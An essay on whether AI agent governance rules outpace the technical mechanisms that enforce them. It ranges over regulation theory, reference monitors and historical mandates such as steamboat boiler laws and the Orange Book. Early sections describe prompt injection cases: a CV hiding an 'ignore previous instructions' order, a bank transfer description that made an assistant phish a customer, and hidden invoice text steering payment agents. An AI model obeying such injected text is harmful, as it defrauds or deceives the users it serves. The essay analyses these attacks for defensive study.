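# Do Governance Rules Run Ahead of Technical Enforcement in AI Agent Security?

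## The claim and what it compares

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through software tools, such as sending email, changing files or making payments. Companies use agents in customer support, programming and finance. Governments, standards bodies and industry groups have steadily issued policies, frameworks and certificates to control them. Many people in the security industry now complain that these rules have grown faster than the mechanisms that can stop an agent from breaking them. The complaint spread in large part because of a survey of 225 leaders, summarised in Kiteworks' *Data-Layer Controls for Agentic AI Governance*, in which more organisations reported monitoring their agents than being able to restrain them. Whether the complaint is true depends on what counts as a mechanism and what "ahead" means.

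### How text can mislead an agent

Most agents run on a large language model (LLM), which predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. Software around the model supplies that text, called the prompt, which includes the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents the task requires. If the model replies with a request to use a tool, the software carries it out. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, notes that designers intend agents to operate without continuous human intervention. An agent can therefore send an email or make a bank transfer without anyone checking the model's reply first.

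In a prompt injection attack, an agent reads some text and its model treats that text as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the model may comply. An LLM does not separate commands from data the way a database can, because it handles everything in the prompt as text from which to predict the next token. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fix the vulnerability completely.

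The attack needs very little access. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test in which the attacker sent a bank customer €0.02 and put the injected text in the transfer's description field. When the customer asked the bank's assistant for recent transactions, the assistant fetched the description and delivered a phishing attack to the customer. Criminals have tried similar attacks. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security firm Zscaler had found websites with hidden text that pushes agents towards cryptocurrency payments. In October 2026, Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* listed an invoice fraud campaign aimed at email agents. According to Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, the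 fake invoices went mostly to financial controllers and contained instructions invisible to human readers. All of these findings come from firms that sell defences, and they show that people attempt the attack but not how often it succeeds.

An agent with no tools can at worst give a bad answer. If an agent can move money or read private files, David C says the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools, and recommends using safeguards outside the LLM to limit what the system can do.

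### One rule in four forms

For example, a firm might use an agent to read and pay incoming invoices, with the rule "pay only approved suppliers, up to $5,000". A fraudster sends a $9,000 invoice with hidden text directing the payment to an unapproved account, and the model attempts the payment.

Suppose first that the rule exists only as a written policy. A policy is a governance tool, which is a rule or procedure that works through people and organisations. Other examples are laws, frameworks, audits and named responsible persons. Staff can consult the policy when they set up the agent, and managers can use it to decide who is accountable for a loss, but it has no effect on the afternoon of the fraud and the $9,000 is still paid out.

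Next the firm copies the rule into the agent's prompt. This probably helps a good deal, since developers train models to give such instructions priority over text in documents. But the rule is now in the same stream of text as the fraudster's order, and the fraudster has already manipulated the model that has to apply it. A bad payment is therefore less likely but still possible. Technical enforcement is a mechanism in the system itself that blocks or stops a forbidden action, whatever people intend or the model outputs. The prompt instruction doesn't meet that definition, although it looks technical because it is part of the system.

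The firm might instead log every payment and have an accountant review the log on Fridays. This is verification, which means checking from outside whether someone has kept a rule. It detects breaches but does not block them. If the accountant sees $9,000 going to an unknown account, they can call the bank, perhaps in time. Regular review also deters dishonest employees, who could lose their jobs, but it is unlikely to deter an anonymous fraudster. Detection can also fail, as in a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent, then uses the agent's wide permissions to modify contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action carries the identity of a trusted agent. Google's payment protocol for agents is a commercial example of verification without blocking. According to Fortune's *Google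 can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the protocol creates records that can show what information each participant received in a disputed transaction, but it does not help when the agent buys something its owner did not approve.

Finally, the firm puts a small payment program between the agent and the bank. The agent can no longer pay anyone directly and can only send payment requests to the program. The program refuses any payment that is over $5,000 or goes to an account not on the list of approved suppliers, so it blocks the $9,000 payment even if the fraudster has completely misled the model. This is technical enforcement, and it required no progress on preventing prompt injection.

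The check enforces only the written rule, which is narrower than what the firm wanted. A misled agent can still pay $4,900 to an approved supplier for goods that never arrived. It can do this four times in a day unless the ceiling applies to the total as well as to each payment. The check also depends on the written policy, since a person has to approve the suppliers and keep the list accurate. A program couldn't enforce a rule such as "pay only for things we need" because it would have nothing to compare the payment with. Computer scientists have a theory of which rules a monitor can enforce.

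### Anderson's reference monitor

The classic test for mechanisms of this kind is half a century old. It comes from Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Guards and locked rooms could keep outsiders away. They were no use against a malicious user with legitimate access, who could write a program to take control of the machine. Anderson's proposal was a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program with a list of what the user behind it may do. The mechanism that implements it has to meet three requirements:

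- It is always invoked, so that no request goes around it.
- It is tamper-proof.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

The payment check can fail any of these requirements. If the agent can edit the supplier list, the check is not tamper-proof. If the agent has a company credit card number, it can bypass the check. The Australian Signals Directorate warns of a subtler failure, in which a system checks permissions once at start-up and an attacker later exploits the outdated approval. Its guidance asks for a decision on each action. The size requirement is easy to meet for a program that compares two values and very hard for an AI model. The guidance also suggests having a second agent check new tasks against policy before they run. This may well catch mistakes, but it doesn't meet Anderson's standard because no one can test a language model completely.

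Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware acted as a kind of monitor by confining each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write files, the program had to call on the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the monitor was not always invoked. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and teams of testers had already broken into it. Anderson thought that similar criticism applied to every other system on the market, and that retrofitting was unlikely to make a system secure. He also doubted that break-in tests could prove a system secure, because they can reveal flaws but a failed attempt leaves the system's security unknown.

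His concept is limited for agents because it assumes that the system has correctly identified the user behind each request. A misled agent makes requests under its own identity but for somebody else's benefit, which security engineers call a confused deputy. The monitor will allow anything within the agent's permissions, so those permissions have to be narrow. David C passes on a principle from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when an LLM processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, this would prevent the invoice agent from paying a stranger's invoice without someone else's approval, which is safe but removes much of the reason for having the agent.

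### Two complaints and three meanings of "ahead"

People who write about AI agents often complain that technology outruns governance. Hover (2026), in *Agentic AI adoption outpaces governance in regulated industries*, says this of finance operations, where agents are already present but the governance framework is not. This is compatible with the claim that governance outruns enforcement, because the complaint compares deployment with rules, while the claim compares rules with the mechanisms that enforce them. Both are true of a firm that put agents to work in January, wrote its policy in June and installed the payment check the following March.

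Some authors make both complaints at once. In TechRadar's *A live operational risk*, Steve Wilson of the security vendor Exabeam writes that enterprises moved fast on agents while governance did not, and then that organisations in many cases adopted frameworks faster than the technical controls those frameworks describe. Nadir Izrael of Armis, another vendor, argues along similar lines in TechRadar's *AI needs rules and rails*. Security vendors have an obvious interest in the second complaint, so it is worth looking for other evidence before accepting or dismissing it.

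*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, an academic review by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), compares deployment with defences and finds that deployment repeatedly comes first. According to the review, several promising defences, including schemes for marking and checking the origin of AI-generated content, work only if institutions coordinate. Current governance does not provide that coordination, so in these cases enforcement has to wait for governance.

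The weakest sense of "ahead" is earlier in date, because a rule nearly always predates the mechanism built to enforce it. For example, no one can program a $5,000 limit before someone has chosen the figure. A more useful measure than the order is the enforcement lag, the time between when a rule takes effect and when a working mechanism that enforces it is in general use.

In another sense, rules are ahead if they are more widely adopted or better funded. Suppose that 90 firms in 100 have a payment policy and 40 have a payment check. Rules are then ahead in adoption, but they may be far behind in funding, since a policy can take an afternoon to write and a check may take a team several months to build. Writers on agent security often treat adoption as a sign of investment, and surveys seldom measure the spending itself. Kiteworks' *The Agent Is Already Inside the Building* refers to the controls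 that organisations "have invested in", and TechInformed's *A CISO's guide to the AI agents containment gap* describes them as investing "in watching", but both rely on the share of organisations that reported having a control. It is also hard to separate rules from enforcement. Both texts count human approval as governance, yet a system that holds a payment until a person approves it does block the payment.

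In the remaining, legal sense, a rule becomes binding before anyone can enforce it by technical means. If a law required firms from next August to prevent all unapproved payments by agents, and no product could do this, every firm with an agent that can make payments would have to switch it off or be in breach. This is the most serious version of the claim, and survey percentages cannot show whether it is true.

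### What a historical case has to record

The claim that rules usually come before enforcement is historical, so we can test it on other technologies by asking the same questions of each. SQL injection, which David C contrasts with prompt injection, can serve as a test case. In this attack, text typed into a web page reaches the database behind it and runs as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this by making the database treat the input as data, whatever it contains.

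| What to record | What to look for | SQL injection, following David C |
|---|---|---|
| When the technology spread | The date of general use, which may be long after invention | A core part of many websites by about 2010 |
| When the rule came | The dates of adoption and of legal effect | No rule in this account |
| When a mechanism worked | The first working version, then general use | Parameterised queries; better defaults after a decade of breaches |
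| What followed | Compliance, continued breaches, or a change to the rule | Attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites |

Without a date for a rule, the case cannot show that enforcement lagged behind one. It counts against the idea that a rule has to come first, because David C credits the improvement to painful experience and better defaults.

Evidence for a general pattern would come from a set of cases chosen without regard to how they ended. In most of them, a binding rule would have to take effect well before the mechanism to enforce it was in general use. Cases in which the mechanism already worked and the rule merely spread it would count against the pattern, as would cases in which the two arrived together. The choice of cases matters because long, embarrassing delays are easier to remember than rules that worked on the first day. How each lag ended also needs recording,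 because industry may have built the mechanism, or the authorities may have postponed or weakened the rule.

A lag in technical enforcement is not always a failure. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, observed that most work on computer security until then had gone into procedural controls, in places where everyone near the machine held the same clearance. Procedures there removed the insider threat by assuming that all insiders were reliable. They became inadequate when the Air Force wanted people without that clearance to use the same machine.

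## Theories of why rules may come first

Lawyers, sociologists and computer scientists have tried to explain why a rule and the mechanism that enforces it might arrive at different times. They disagree about how long the enforcement lag should last and how it should end, and some argue that it never ends.

### Law that arrives late

The best-known theory, the pacing problem, concerns a different delay. It holds that technology tends to change faster than law can follow. The legal scholar Gary Marchant wrote about it in a 2011 book on the growing gap between the two. In *Could regulating the creators deliver trustworthy AI?*, Ní Fhaoláin and Hines (2020) argue that AI develops so quickly and crosses borders so easily that legislatures and courts cannot adequately protect people's rights. They suggest a licensed profession of "AI architects", partly because a profession can amend its code faster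 than a legislature can act.

The Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980, explains why waiting may not help. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, many people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) similarly argues that rules that do not single out any technology may be impossible to implement once widespread adoption has led to harm. It therefore accepts some rules tied to technical features, such as the amount of computing power used to train a model, on three conditions: a general rule must be demonstrably impractical, the risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits must outweigh the harms. It gives nuclear safety as an example of a field that needs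 such specific rules.

Both theories compare law with the spread of technology, so neither settles whether law comes before technical enforcement. Engineers may solve a problem years before a slow legislature acts, as they did with SQL injection, and then the law has no enforcement lag. But they may also take even longer than the legislature. A profession that amends its code quickly would speed up the rules but not the mechanisms that enforce them, so it could lengthen the lag.

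The dilemma is similarly inconclusive, because technical enforcement could lag far behind a rule whether legislators act early or late. If they act early, they must write the rule before anyone knows what a mechanism should block. If they wait, they can describe the harm precisely, but firms then have to add the mechanism to systems already in use, and Anderson doubted that retrofitting could make a computer secure.

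### Rules about management

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) starts from what a regulator can find out and distinguishes three kinds of rule by the stage of a firm's work each targets. For firms that use AI agents to process invoices, a technology-based rule might require a payment check of a particular design. A performance-based rule might cap fraud losses and let firms decide how to stay under the cap. A management-based rule would make each firm work out how someone could mislead its agent, choose safeguards and keep records.

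Which kind is practical depends on how much it costs the government to measure results, how much firms differ from one another, and how much they change over time.

| | Firms work alike and their technology is stable | Firms differ or their technology keeps changing |
|---|---|---|
| Results are cheap to measure | Technology or performance rule | Performance rule |
| Results are costly to measure | Technology rule | Management rule |

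Food safety is one of their examples. American meat inspectors traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses, which is a poor way to detect microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring each meat and poultry processor to identify where hazards could arise in its own process, set limits at those points, monitor them and keep records. Processors chose the limits themselves, but had to correct any failure and keep the affected products off the market. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals required firms to write a plan for using smaller quantities and have an authorised planner certify it, but didn't require them to follow the plan.

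The case for management rules is that firms usually know more than the government about how to reduce their own risks. But they have less reason to do so. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms will probably not implement costly plans unless the regulator can make them take the public goal seriously. There is some evidence that regulators can do this. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) cites studies that found less toxic air pollution in US states with planning laws and fewer food-borne illnesses after the food safety rules were introduced.

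Coglianese and Crum put AI in the bottom right corner of the table. AI systems differ in purpose, design and training data, and they keep changing. Their harms are often too numerous or too hard to define for an outside regulator to monitor. A fixed rule can also fail to achieve its purpose. For example, if a rule bans race as an input, a model can still learn to discriminate by using zip codes. Coglianese and Crum regard Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act as a management rule because it requires a continuous risk management process for high-risk systems.

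They do allow exceptions. An AI-assisted car brake can take the same test as any other brake, and a regulator could require a chatbot to give crisis line details to anyone who asks how to self-harm. They also expect that without audits, some firms will produce the required analyses and plans only as a formality.

This theory fits some parts of agent security better than others. No regulator could write the list of approved suppliers for every firm, and next year's agents will have different tools, but an inspector can easily test whether a payment program enforces its spending limit. The theory therefore predicts management rules for agents in general and is compatible with technical requirements for particular actions, such as payments. It also predicts that management rules will come before any specific mechanism and remain in force after one exists, because the regulator never intended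 to name one. Measuring the enforcement lag of such a rule makes little sense until a firm's own plan names a safeguard.

Coglianese and Lazer were writing about governments, but standards bodies make similar choices. The international information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 is a management-system standard, which prescribes how an organisation manages a risk rather than what its product must do. *Position: AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is insufficient for AI, because the same model may behave differently in situations that nobody considered when it was certified. The paper calls for standards that cover how a deployed model behaves.

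### Rules on paper

A more cynical explanation is that organisations adopt rules for the sake of appearances. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that much formal structure exists because outsiders expect it. A safety department and No Smoking signs make a company look responsible rather than negligent to courts and insurers, whether or not anyone obeys the signs. Adopting the expected structure brings legitimacy and money even if it doesn't improve the work.

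The rules an organisation is expected to adopt often suit its work badly, because they are general and the work is specific. Rules from different sources may also conflict. If the organisation inspected its own compliance closely, it would mostly create a public record of its failures. Refusing the rules, admitting that it ignores them or promising to reform would each reduce its legitimacy. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations respond by decoupling, which means separating formal policy from daily practice. They keep the policy, let staff do the work as they see fit and avoid inspection. According to Meyer and Rowan, outsiders such as accrediting agencies and government bodies tend to cooperate by accepting credentials at face value, because this is more stable than inspecting.

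Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling a stable solution, so on their theory a firm could keep a policy on agents indefinitely without building a way to enforce it. They don't regard decoupling as fraud. Staff who publicly commit themselves to the rules often work hard behind the scenes to keep things running. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether decoupled organisations are less effective overall. Their article offers propositions for others to test, with examples from schools, hospitals and businesses, and doesn't measure how common decoupling is.

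Meyer and Rowan expect decoupling mainly where outsiders find results hard to evaluate. This is also one of the conditions under which Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for management rules. If both are right, regulators tend to write management rules in the areas where firms can most easily comply only on paper.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that another form of decoupling has become more common and more important, in which an organisation carries out its policy but the policy doesn't achieve its end. Suppose a firm's policy is for an accountant to review the invoice agent's payments every Friday. If nobody does the review, there is a gap between policy and practice. If the accountant does it every Friday but the bank can recover a payment only within two days, the firm may still lose the money, which is a gap between means and ends.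 A survey of whether the firm carries out its policy would detect only the first gap.

*From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, a research review by Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022), gives the example of the British police, who adopted part-time working but gained only slightly more part-time posts. Bromley and Powell expect such gaps to make organisations ever more complex, keep them in perpetual reform and divert resources from their core goals. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* similarly predicts that AI risk management, on its current path, will multiply technical practices without sufficiently reducing harm.

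A hopeful reply to Meyer and Rowan is that a policy adopted for show can later change practice. Jabbouri and colleagues describe how growing monitoring and evaluation have pushed organisations to put more effort into policies they had first adopted symbolically. A written policy probably helps, because it gives an auditor something to compare practice with. On this view, decoupling is often temporary, and how long it lasts depends on how closely outsiders look. But more effort will not necessarily close the gap between means and ends. Ní Fhaoláin and Hines also cite research by Huising and Silbey, who concluded that a management system does not by itself ensure compliance and that individuals have to act and accept responsibility.

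### Rules that demand an invention

Technology forcing means setting a legal requirement that no available technology yet meets, so that industry must develop one that does. The usual example is the US Congress's 1970 limits on car exhaust. The rule comes first on purpose, and the lag should end when industry produces the missing mechanism.

The economic argument is that a firm has little incentive to pay for research into a safeguard that mainly protects other people. A deadline with a penalty gives the firm a reason to pay, and also creates a market for any supplier that finds a solution.

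This can work only if the requirement is achievable, the penalty costs more than the research, and firms believe the government will enforce the deadline. Firms may doubt that it will, because if they all miss the deadline, the government may postpone it rather than shut down an industry. Inspectors must also be able to tell whether a product meets the requirement, a point Coglianese and Lazer make about all performance rules. They add that a rule requiring a particular technology can remove the incentive to look for a better or cheaper one, which suggests that a government hoping for inventions should specify the result instead.

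A law against exceeding an agent's payment ceiling would meet the measurement condition, but it would hardly force an invention, since a simple payment program can already enforce the ceiling. A law that no agent may ever follow injected text would require new technology, but it seems a poor candidate for technology forcing, given David C's doubts about a complete fix. Inspectors would also struggle to confirm success, because failed attacks prove little, as Anderson noted of break-in tests. The only way for firms to comply might be to take away the agent's tools.

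### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

Some mechanisms are logically impossible, so no amount of government pressure will produce them. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out the limits of what monitors of the kind Anderson proposed can enforce. The monitor he analyses watches a program step by step and halts it if the next step would break the policy. It can base that decision on what the program has done so far, but not on what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

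Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy is a safety property, meaning roughly that some bad thing never happens. More exactly, the policy must have three features:

- It is possible to judge each run of the program by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can put it right.
- Any run that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

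Let σ be a run of a program and σ[..i] its first i steps. A set G of permitted runs is a safety property if, for every σ outside G, there is some i such that σ[..i] followed by any continuation τ is also outside G. Every forbidden run therefore reaches a step after which no continuation can make it permitted, and a monitor that stops the program just before that step enforces the policy.

"Never send this file outside the company" is a policy of this kind, because the violation happens at an identifiable step. Schneider gives a stricter example, in which a program may not send any messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states to enforce this. It starts in "no file read", in which the program may send messages. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves permanently to "file read" and halts the program if it then tries to send anything.

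Even so, the designer has to identify every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that some may be buried deep in the system. A harder problem is that an agent could read the file and then describe its contents in an email without attaching it. To prevent this, the firm would need an information-flow policy, which is not a safety property. Whether the email reveals anything about the file depends on what the agent would have written if the file had been different, and the monitor can't observe a run that didn't happen. It can prevent the leak only by enforcing something stricter, such as the ban on all messages after reading a file, which also blocks harmless emails.

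The rule "use this data only for its original purpose" is difficult in another way, because the same action can serve different purposes and an observer can't be sure which one applies. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) describes a hypothetical hospital doctor who sends a patient's X-ray to his own private practice for a special test. If he needs the test for a diagnosis, he is sending the record for treatment, which US health privacy law allows. If the X-ray already shows clearly what is wrong, he may be doing it for profit.

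Tschantz and colleagues propose a form of verification, an audit that catches some violations. The auditor builds a mathematical model of the doctor's situation, including the patient's condition, the available actions and how well each would serve treatment. If none of the best plans for treatment involves sending the record, the auditor can conclude that the doctor sent it for some other reason. If at least one does, the auditor doesn't find a violation.

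A monitor can enforce a rule about purpose if someone first replaces the purpose with something observable. De Masellis, Ghidini and Ranise (2015), in *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies*, use a formal logic of events in time to give such policies a precise meaning, and can then construct a run-time monitor from them. For example, a shop might define "for delivery" as any use of a customer's address between the dispatch of a parcel and its arrival. The monitor would then block any use outside that period, but it would not stop an employee from copying the address for marketing while the parcel was on its way. Designers of policy languages for agents have to make similar substitutions.

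Schneider's result applies only to monitors that enforce a policy by halting the program. Later researchers proved that a monitor that can also insert or suppress actions can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. Monitors of Schneider's type also cannot enforce some safety properties. For example, they cannot guarantee that no user will wait more than ten seconds, because halting a program does not stop time from passing. Basin and colleagues (2012) refined the theory to separate actions that a mechanism can prevent from those that it can only observe. Schneider also left out tools that analyse a program before it runs, which can sometimes prove that it will never break a policy.

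Technology can therefore help enforce a rule about purpose, but a monitor for such a rule will usually be stricter or looser than the rule itself. The enforcement lag for the exact rule may never end. Someone can instead rewrite the rule as one that a monitor can check.

### Telling the theories apart

If a law required firms to control their agents' payments, and five years later most firms had a policy but no technical check on payments, that result could fit almost any of these theories. Other evidence is needed to tell them apart.

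| Further observation | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| Suitable checks were on sale all along, and firms installed them once inspections began | Decoupling of policy from practice |
| Firms follow their procedures faithfully, but losses do not fall | Decoupling of means from ends |
| Firms use varied safeguards of their own choice, and losses fall | Management-based regulation |
| No check existed when the law passed, and firms developed one to meet the deadline | Technology forcing |
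| The law concerns the purpose of a payment, and the available checks cover only amounts and recipients | Schneider's limit on monitors |

The table omits the pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma because they concern how late the law itself was. The other explanations can be true together. A firm might neglect its policy about purposes both because no monitor could enforce it and because no one inspects. The timing of changes is especially informative, since a sudden improvement after inspections begin would be hard to explain if the enforcement mechanism had been missing.

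Theory alone cannot show how often any of these patterns occurs. Coglianese and Lazer chose three fields that already had management rules, and Meyer and Rowan chose illustrations that suited their argument. Schneider proved what his monitors cannot do, but finding out how many real rules are safety properties would require counting them.

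## Case histories of mandates for new technology

Three American mandates are documented well enough to compare the rules with the technology needed to meet them: the steamboat acts of 1838 and 1852, the Defense Department's computer security criteria of 1983, and the car exhaust limits of 1970. In each case the government wanted machines safer or cleaner than those on the market. The cases differ in how much of the necessary technology already existed and how officials checked the result.

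### Steamboat boilers

By the 1830s most steamboats on the Mississippi, the Ohio and other western rivers ran on high-pressure boilers, iron cylinders of water with hot pipes called flues running through them. A burst boiler could destroy the boat. In March 1840 the U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce counted 103 boiler failures on American steamboats, which had killed 886 people.

An explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis in 1830. Nobody agreed on the cause, and the House of Representatives asked the Treasury to investigate. The Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to run experiments. This is considered the first federal grant for scientific research (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*). The physicist Alexander Dallas Bache led the work. His team watched boiling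 water through a glass window in a small test boiler and set up full-sized boilers in a quarry (Bernhardt, 2008, *The Practical Engineers’ Rebellion*).

The experiments disproved several popular theories of boiler explosions. The team showed that water in an overheated boiler doesn't break down into hydrogen and oxygen, as many people had thought when they blamed explosions on the hydrogen. When the team injected water into very hot steam, the pressure fell, and it fell further the more water they injected. This contradicted the theory that the water flashed into vapour and burst the boiler. The team also showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure.

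These findings reached few of the people who ran steamboats. The Institute published them in its journal and printed only 500 separate copies. In 1840 the Senate committee still partly blamed explosions on foam that turned instantly to steam in an overheated boiler, much like the theory that Bache's team had disproved. The Commissioner of Patents finally circulated long extracts in 1849, in a report printed in 10,000 copies.

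Congress had meanwhile passed the first federal safety regulation, the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*. It did so in July 1838, three months after the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed at least 120 people. From 1 October 1838 a steamboat needed a new licence to carry passengers or goods, and to keep it the owner had to produce a certificate every six months that the boilers were "sound and fit for use". The penalty for running without a licence was $500. If a boiler burst, the courts would presume negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, and crew members whose carelessness killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour.

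Inspections were weak despite the harsh penalties. The owner requested the inspection and paid the inspector $5 for it. The act did not define "sound". The Senate committee found that some inspectors had issued certificates on the captain's word, without boarding the boat. The act set no penalty for this, not even dismissal. Lawsuits were also rare, partly because many owners were too poor to pay damages.

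The committee thought that the only practical way to determine a boiler's strength was a hydrostatic test, in which an inspector fills the boiler with water and pumps up the pressure. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler usually leaks or cracks instead of exploding. The 1838 act did not require this test, so inspectors rarely if ever used it.

One of the act's few precise instructions may have been dangerous. Crews had to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, to keep the pressure down. But on most boats, the pump that supplied the boiler with water ran off the engine and stopped with it. The committee argued that opening the valve while the pump was stopped used up the remaining water faster and exposed the flues to the fire.

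The U.S. Congress replaced the inspection system for passenger steamers on 30 August 1852, and the new rules took effect on the western rivers on 1 January 1853.

| | 1838 act | 1852 act |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Chosen by a judge when an owner applied | Permanent officials with practical knowledge of boilers, under nine supervisors |
| Pay | $5 from the owner for each inspection | A government salary; an inspector who took other fees lost the job |
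| Boiler test | The inspector's opinion | A yearly hydrostatic test, at 1.5 times the working pressure for high-pressure boilers |
| Pressure limit | None | 110 pounds per square inch for a standard new high-pressure boiler, with others rated by comparison |
| Engineers | "Experienced and skilful", with no examination | Examined and licensed each year; inspectors could revoke the licence |
| False certificates | No penalty | A fine of up to $500, six months in prison, or both |

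"Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966), by the historian John Burke, presents this history as increasingly enlightened regulation replacing a failed unregulated system. Langlois and colleagues tested that account with new estimates of explosions, deaths and traffic on the western rivers. The averages below come from their yearly figures.

| Period | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
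|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838, before federal rules | 3.4 | 29 |
| 1839–1852, under the 1838 act | 0.9 | 9 |
| 1853–1860, under the 1852 act | 0.2 | 3 |

Travel had been getting safer for years before the 1838 act, so the improvement this table shows after it may not be due to the act. Langlois and colleagues separated the long-term trend from any additional drop after each act, and found no significant effect for the 1838 act and a clear one for the 1852 act. From 1853 to 1860, explosions per mile averaged a little over a third of the rate expected from the earlier trend.

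Some of that drop may have had other causes. Pumps that kept working while the boat was stopped came into wide use shortly before 1852, as did better water gauges and stronger boiler ends. But when Langlois and colleagues tested 1848 or 1850 as the date of the change instead, the effect disappeared, so the law probably caused much of the drop. Burke's picture of a system out of control is harder to defend, because the danger of a given journey was already falling before the 1852 act. A letter in Scientific American recalled that disasters had been "constantly on the increase" before the act, an understandable impression given that traffic on the western rivers grew from about 770 million person-miles in 1840 to about 2 billion in 1852.

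The hydrostatic test is verification, although it had unusual force because a boat that failed could not get its licence. The 1852 act also called for technical enforcement. Inspectors could put one safety valve out of the crew's reach, and every high-pressure boiler had to carry a metal alloy that would melt and release steam if the boiler got too hot. The Treasury preferred to use the alloy in a device called the Evans Patent Safety Guard, which it had installed on hundreds of boats by 1855.

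Bernhardt writes that the guard apparently did not work well, and chemists spent much of the 1850s trying to produce an alloy that melted at the right temperature. Steamboat engineers called the guard "humbug" and resented losing control of their own machinery. The government prosecuted one engineer in 1859 for interfering with a guard, but by the early 1860s the engineers' resistance had ended its use. Explosions had stayed rare while the main automatic safeguard was failing, which suggests that testing boilers and licensing engineers did more than the guard to prevent them.

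From 1838 to 1852, no American law made anyone use the boiler safety measures that already existed, and the delay had little to do with missing technology. Inspectors could have used hydrostatic tests from the start, and the Senate committee was asking for them by 1840. France already required two safety valves and two fusible plates on each boiler.

### Secure computers and the Orange Book

The Defense Department faced a harder technical problem. In 1970 experts reported to it that current technology could not protect secret files on a computer shared with people who lacked clearance. The Air Force then backed a project to rebuild an operating system around Anderson's reference monitor, but the funding collapsed in 1976. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) recounts how the department then planned to publish criteria, grade commercial products against them, and let computer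 companies compete, instead of commissioning secure systems.

The *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, came out in August 1983. NIST (1985) dates the final version to 26 December 1985. The criteria had seven grades. Lipner, who reviewed the book before publication, lists the systems that officials drafting the criteria in 1982 expected to fit each grade.

| Grade | Main requirement | Expected example in 1982 |
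|---|---|---|
| D | None | Unevaluated products |
| C1 | Users can control access to their files | Unix and most other mature commercial systems |
| C2 | As C1, with records of what each user does | Security add-ons for IBM mainframes, already on sale |
| B1 | Secrecy labels that the system enforces | A modified version of Honeywell's GCOS |
| B2 | As B1, with a more rigorous design | Multics, a research system that Honeywell sold |
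| B3 | As B2, with a security core small enough to analyse | The system the Air Force project never finished |
| A1 | As B3, with a mathematically verified design | Several government research projects |

The important step is from C to B. At the C grades, a file's owner decides who may read it, which Lipner calls discretionary security. From B1 upwards, security is mandatory. The system gives each file a label, such as Secret, and each user a clearance, and stops any program from copying Secret data into a file that a person with a lower clearance can read, even if the program is running for the file's owner. The department's experts thought only mandatory security could protect secrets on a shared machine. They called B1 "training wheels" and expected companies to move quickly to B2 and above.

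A company that wanted a grade submitted its product to the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, where a team of evaluators decided whether it met the criteria. The first results, in 1984, surprised companies that had followed the drafting and thought they knew what would pass. IBM's add-on RACF, which an early draft had named as an example of C2, received only C1, apparently because it did not ensure that new files contained no data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought that such a check would slow the system too much. A competing product that had the check received C2.

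Many disputes were about what the requirements meant. C2 required controls on "named objects", such as files and programs, but it was unclear whether a channel through which two programs exchange messages counted as one. Evaluators and companies argued over such questions in an online forum that collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. Evaluators also began to insist on extensive design documents, even for the lower grades, because they could not otherwise understand the products. Companies hired people to write these documents, which evaluators read but developers did not use, so the spending did not improve the products.

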